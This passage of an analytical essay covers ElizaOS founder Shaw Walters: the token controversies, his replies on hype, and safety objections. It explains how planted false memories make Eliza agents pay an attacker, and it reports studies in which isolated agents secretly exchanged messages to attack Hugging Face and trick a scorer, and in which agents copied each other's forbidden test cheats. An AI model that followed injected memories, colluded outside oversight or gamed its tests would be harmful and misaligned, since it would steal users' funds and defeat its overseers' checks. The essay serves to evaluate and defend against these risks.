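The complaint also cited the launch of a second Eliza-branded token in November 2024, after Walters had said there would be no new coin. The second token passed $80 million in total value within an hour, while the first fell about 87%. The complaint alleged that Walters had been working on the new token for at least two weeks. When community members confronted him at the time, he more or less conceded the overlap, though not any wrongdoing. He replied that a team had approached the project and that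 they had been "cooking with them for like 10 days", according to The Block's *Competing AI agent tokens within ai16z community cause debate as prices whipsaw*.

*Pikabea v. Walters* ended in a private settlement, without a court ruling on the merits. The court dismissed Pikabea's claims with prejudice and those of the proposed class without prejudice, so other buyers could still try to sue. The Block reported that Walters called the claim "ridiculous" and said the team had settled because it lacked the money to fight.

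The explanation about money is plausible, since Eliza Labs had shut down in April with its treasury running out. A settlement on those terms is very weak evidence of who was right. I think calling the autonomy claim "ridiculous" is too strong, given what the project had published about itself.

### Replies to the charge of hype

Walters responded to the complaint that Eliza is a wrapper around ChatGPT by saying that customers matter more than what a product wraps. He told Bankless that nothing about Eliza was particularly outstanding technically, and that its value lay in making it easy to run an agent on social media. This was easy partly because Eliza accessed Twitter the way an ordinary browser does, which avoided paying $5,000 a month for official access. That is an advantage for developers, but it also gives X an obvious motive for its later demand that Eliza Labs buy a license.

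Walters mostly agreed with the critics about junk bots. He told Delphi that many people just downloaded the tools, showed them off and pushed a token. He compared this to dogs playing poker, where people are amazed at first that the dogs can play at all, but after a few weeks ask whether any of them are winning. He expected useful agents to attract users while everyone blocked the rest. He also acknowledged that there were so many promotional bots because Eliza was easy to set up, so relying on users to block them leaves other people to deal with a problem his software helped cause.

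The BlockchainGamer.biz interviewer asked Walters whether his online persona made people take ElizaOS less seriously. Walters said he saw himself as "a comedian and a performance artist", and that a product needs jokes and provocation because people won't share it otherwise. But he admitted that "very rarely do the product and the hype match." He said Eliza got attention a year earlier, when the models were too weak, and became capable after the attention had moved elsewhere.

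This seems right to me. It is probably the best defense of the software, since a developer who tried Eliza too early lost a few evenings and could come back when the models improved. It is a much weaker defense of the token, because someone who bought ai16z when attention peaked had paid for capabilities that, by Walters's own account, did not exist yet.

Walters now says he will never support or launch another token linked to Eliza. In August 2026 he told holders that they should expect no buybacks or other help, and that the existing token was "completely ngmi", slang for "not gonna make it". In 2024 he had also said there would be no new coin, and as recently as early 2026 he planned to give tokens to contributors to Hyperscape, his open-source game. But he has kept his latest pledge so far, and Eliza's new contributor program pays in USDC.

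## Safety objections and Walters's replies

In March 2025, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation showed in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* that a stranger could make an Eliza agent send cryptocurrency to the wrong address by planting false records in its memory. They chose Eliza because so many crypto agents ran on it. Parts of Walters's reply hold up. He has said much less about whether AI could be catastrophic, and what he has said is less clear.

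### How the attack works

Eliza kept a single conversation history for each agent, shared across all users and platforms, and fed recent parts of it back to the model. This is useful to a community because the agent can remember what the group decided last week. But neither the software nor the model checked who had written an entry. Patlan and colleagues explain in a later version of the paper that anyone who could chat with the agent could add an entry that looked like a genuine part of its history.

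In prompt injection, the better-known attack on agents, someone puts an instruction in a message or web page and hopes the model will follow it immediately. Memory injection has a delayed effect. The agent stores the planted text and keeps chatting normally. When another user later asks for a transfer, the model reads the false record along with the request and fills in the attacker's address. In the researchers' demonstration, which used test currency with no market value, a record they planted on Discord redirected a payment requested on X.

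Patlan and colleagues also got an agent to send a tiny amount of real currency, 0.001 ether, by asking for it in a reply on X. They report that marking outside text as untrusted stopped that attack but not memory injection.

Eliza kept its private keys away from the model, but the attacker didn't need them, because the model's output determined when and whom to pay, and the wallet plugin carried out the payments.

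The team built CrAIBench to measure the problem more broadly. The benchmark has 166 simulated crypto tasks, including transfers, trades and DAO votes, and 685 attacks on them. Prompt injection almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four models in the main test, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time.

An attempt to steal from a real Eliza agent wouldn't necessarily succeed half the time, because the benchmark gives the model the false memory directly. A real attacker would have to plant the memory first, and the software might never retrieve it. The four models tested are also old now, and the more capable ones resisted better, so current models may do better still. But the missing check on who wrote a memory is a flaw in the software around the model, so a better model makes it harder to exploit but doesn't remove it.

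### Which defenses helped

Warning the model about suspicious instructions helped only a little, and so did telling it to ask for confirmation. Confirmation did little because the agent asked the user for permission with the attacker's address already filled in, according to d'Oleire Uquillas's summary for Princeton's AI lab, *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*.

Three programs for detecting prompt injection also did poorly, according to Patlan and colleagues. The best of them, Meta's PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the false memories, probably because a fake record of an old conversation doesn't look like an instruction. Another, DataSentinel, wrongly flagged 40% of harmless tasks.

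Fine-tuning worked far better than cautionary instructions. The team trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 harmless requests. On single-step tasks, this reduced successful attacks from 85.1% (103 of 121) to 1.7% (2 of 121), while cautionary instructions alone only reduced them to 55.4%. The fine-tuned model was also slightly better at ordinary tasks.

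This favors open models, since any developer with the computing power can fine-tune one this way. But each test task had only one step, and the attacks were of the same general kind as those in the training data. Real attackers would look for kinds the training had missed.

### The exchange over authentication

Walters told Ars Technica in May 2025 that whoever runs an agent can require validation and authentication before it makes a payment, according to Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* (2025). He accepted that the research raised questions about agents with more control over the computers they run on. Atharv Singh Patlan, the paper's lead co-author, replied that the attack defeats any defense based on users' roles, because "whenever a transfer is called, it would end up sending to the attacker's address."

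Suppose a shop owner tells her agent to pay a supplier $500. The software correctly confirms that the request came from her, but the agent sends the money to an attacker. Patlan is right that controlling who can ask for a payment doesn't solve this problem.

Walters's reply is much stronger if "validation" includes checking the payment itself. Ordinary code could compare the recipient's address with a list the owner has approved. It could also send the final address to the owner's phone and wait for her to accept it. A false memory can't change either check because neither relies on the model, though the second requires the owner to read the address. Patlan and colleagues also suggest both measures, so the two sides agree more than their exchange in the press implies.

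Both measures have drawbacks. Approving every payment by hand removes much of the point of having an agent. An approved list suits a shop that pays the same ten suppliers, but it is a nuisance for anyone who often deals with new addresses. A list that also covered tokens would have suited ai16z especially badly, because the fund's agent was meant to buy new tokens that strangers recommended.

Walters is less convincing on who should add these checks. Part of Eliza's appeal was that users who couldn't program could give an agent a wallet by pasting in a key. These users are the least likely to write their own payment controls, so building safe defaults into the wallet plugin would make more sense.

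He has also defended giving agents money by pointing to spending caps enforced by smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. This is probably his best answer, because the limit is outside the model. A cap limits the loss from theft but doesn't prevent it. With a limit of $100 a day, an attack that nobody notices for two weeks costs $1,400. The cap only works if the agent's own key can't raise it.

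The sealed hardware planned for ai16z's agent addresses a different problem. In ChainCatcher's translation of the Delphi interview, Walters said people wanted the hardware to stop a self-governing agent from stealing the money. Outsiders can also use it to verify which code is running, but an agent with a false memory could run the right code and still pay the wrong person.

In February 2026 Walters said that nobody can build a fully secure system, because an agent is "more like a human and less like a calculator." If his 2025 reply meant that a careful operator could make an agent safe, this partly retracts it. But it is also a good reason to have spending caps. Companies can't make their employees fully secure either, and they get by with approval limits, second signatures and audits.

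The comparison with humans leaves out scale. A con artist usually has to fool clerks one at a time, but a message that fools one Eliza agent may also fool thousands of others running the same model and code.

### Are many competing agents safer than one?

Walters made his main argument about catastrophic risk in the same Delphi interview. He described superintelligence as a model powerful enough to control the world, and thought it could emerge if large companies such as Microsoft were the only ones building it. If many developers built it instead, as in his internet-like version of AGI, he argued that it would be very hard for one agent to attack another because none could be much stronger than the rest.

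Walters has a point about concentration, since nobody could check a company that had the only such system. But competition makes AI safe only if the systems stay similar in strength and don't join forces, and if defending is about as easy as attacking.

Walters gave a reason to doubt the first assumption. He expected progress to become exponential once agents wrote and reviewed their own code, and said everyone should do all they could to get there faster. The faster progress is, the more a small lead matters. A developer three months behind has about 84% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only 12.5% if it doubles every month.

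He also expected energy to limit how far models could grow, unless they had nuclear reactors to support them. That limit would not be the same for everyone, though. He mentioned in the same answer that Microsoft was investing in nuclear power, which few open-source developers can do. Even if all agents were equally capable, a company running a million of them would have a large advantage over someone running ten.

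Two studies from 2026 bear on the second assumption, although neither addresses Walters. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The agents cooperated because they had the same goal. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the incident for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. They found that many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some risked failing their own task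 by running experiments to get information for the group.

These agents all worked for one company on similar tasks, so they are an imperfect guide to how rival agents with different owners would behave. Wijk and colleagues also had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. But the agents needed only a shared interest and somewhere to leave messages to cooperate. Agents with different owners can have both, and Eliza's connectors are designed to put its agents on social networks.

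Bad behavior can also spread without anyone planning it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that included a faulty test. Agents could pass the test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

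One of these experiments is relevant to Walters's plan for some agents to write Eliza's code while others review it. In it, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, where it was nearly always labeled as rejected. Hiding rejected work from the agents that write code might help.

Other results are more encouraging for Walters. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, warnings from honest agents reduced the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 with no warning to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. These results suggest that a mixture of differently trained models could resist bad behavior better than many copies of one model, and that agents can restrain each other to some extent. Warnings were much less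 effective once a cheat had been accepted, when 82% of agents still cheated. Having many owners also doesn't guarantee a mixture, because they may all choose the same popular model.

The memory injection study is a good counterexample to the third assumption, that defending is about as easy as attacking. The attacker was no stronger than the agent and needed only a chat account, while the defender has to catch every false record. More generally, an AI system can hurt people without overpowering other AI systems. If someone used one to help make a pathogen and then released it, a thousand equally capable systems could not simply undo the release. If the model's weights were open, no one could recall the model either, so the same permanence that protects developers from the labs would also protect the attacker.

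### P(doom)

In early 2026, BlockchainGamer.biz asked Walters for his P(doom), the probability he gives to AI leading to catastrophe. He declined to give one number, saying smart people too often try to reduce something very complex to a single figure. "I just don't believe in doom," he said, because the world is a dynamic system that responds to what happens to it. But he then said his P(doom) had at least ten dimensions and was low on some of them, "but mostly it's pretty high."

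Refusing to give a number is reasonable when nobody has defined doom. But a defined outcome, such as AI killing most people by 2050, has a single probability however many ways it could happen. That probability is at least as high as the probability of the most likely way. Small risks also add up, so ten independent ways with a 5% chance each give a total of about 40%. If Walters's dimensions are different ways for the same catastrophe to happen, "mostly it's pretty high" implies a high P(doom).

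He may have meant that he expects a lot of serious harm but not the end of everything. That would fit his remark that the future will contain the best and worst cases at once, and his complaint that politicians were ignoring "the giant scary monster right behind them", by which he mainly meant AI taking people's jobs.

Later in the interview, though, he hoped that agents betting in Babylon, his simulated social network, could one day answer questions such as "What's P(doom)?" with a single number, and gave 0.42 as an example. A prediction market is a poor tool for this question. Nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world, so there is little reason to bet on it, and the price would probably be too low.

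### Alignment, regulation and a pause

In his known interviews and posts, Walters doesn't set out a worked-out position on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), regulating AI or pausing its development. He may have said more on Prashant Choubey's podcast VC10X. The show notes list more than six minutes on the risks of AI and about three on AI trying to avoid being shut off, but they don't include his answers.

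His other remarks suggest he would oppose a pause. He wanted to speed up development of agents that build themselves, and he told CoinDesk that with unlimited money he would spend all day working on AGI. His view on regulation is less clear. He told BlockchainGamer.biz that the legal system could not keep up with AI, but he did not call for new laws.

His plans for software that nobody controls may matter more for safety than any of these remarks. In the same interview he said he wanted online games to run without an owner: "I don't own it. You don't own it. It's just out there." He was also working on computing services that would run the same way. His answer to the memory injection study relied on an administrator to set limits and approve payments. An agent running on a system without an owner might have no administrator, and it is unclear who would correct its memory or shut it down.
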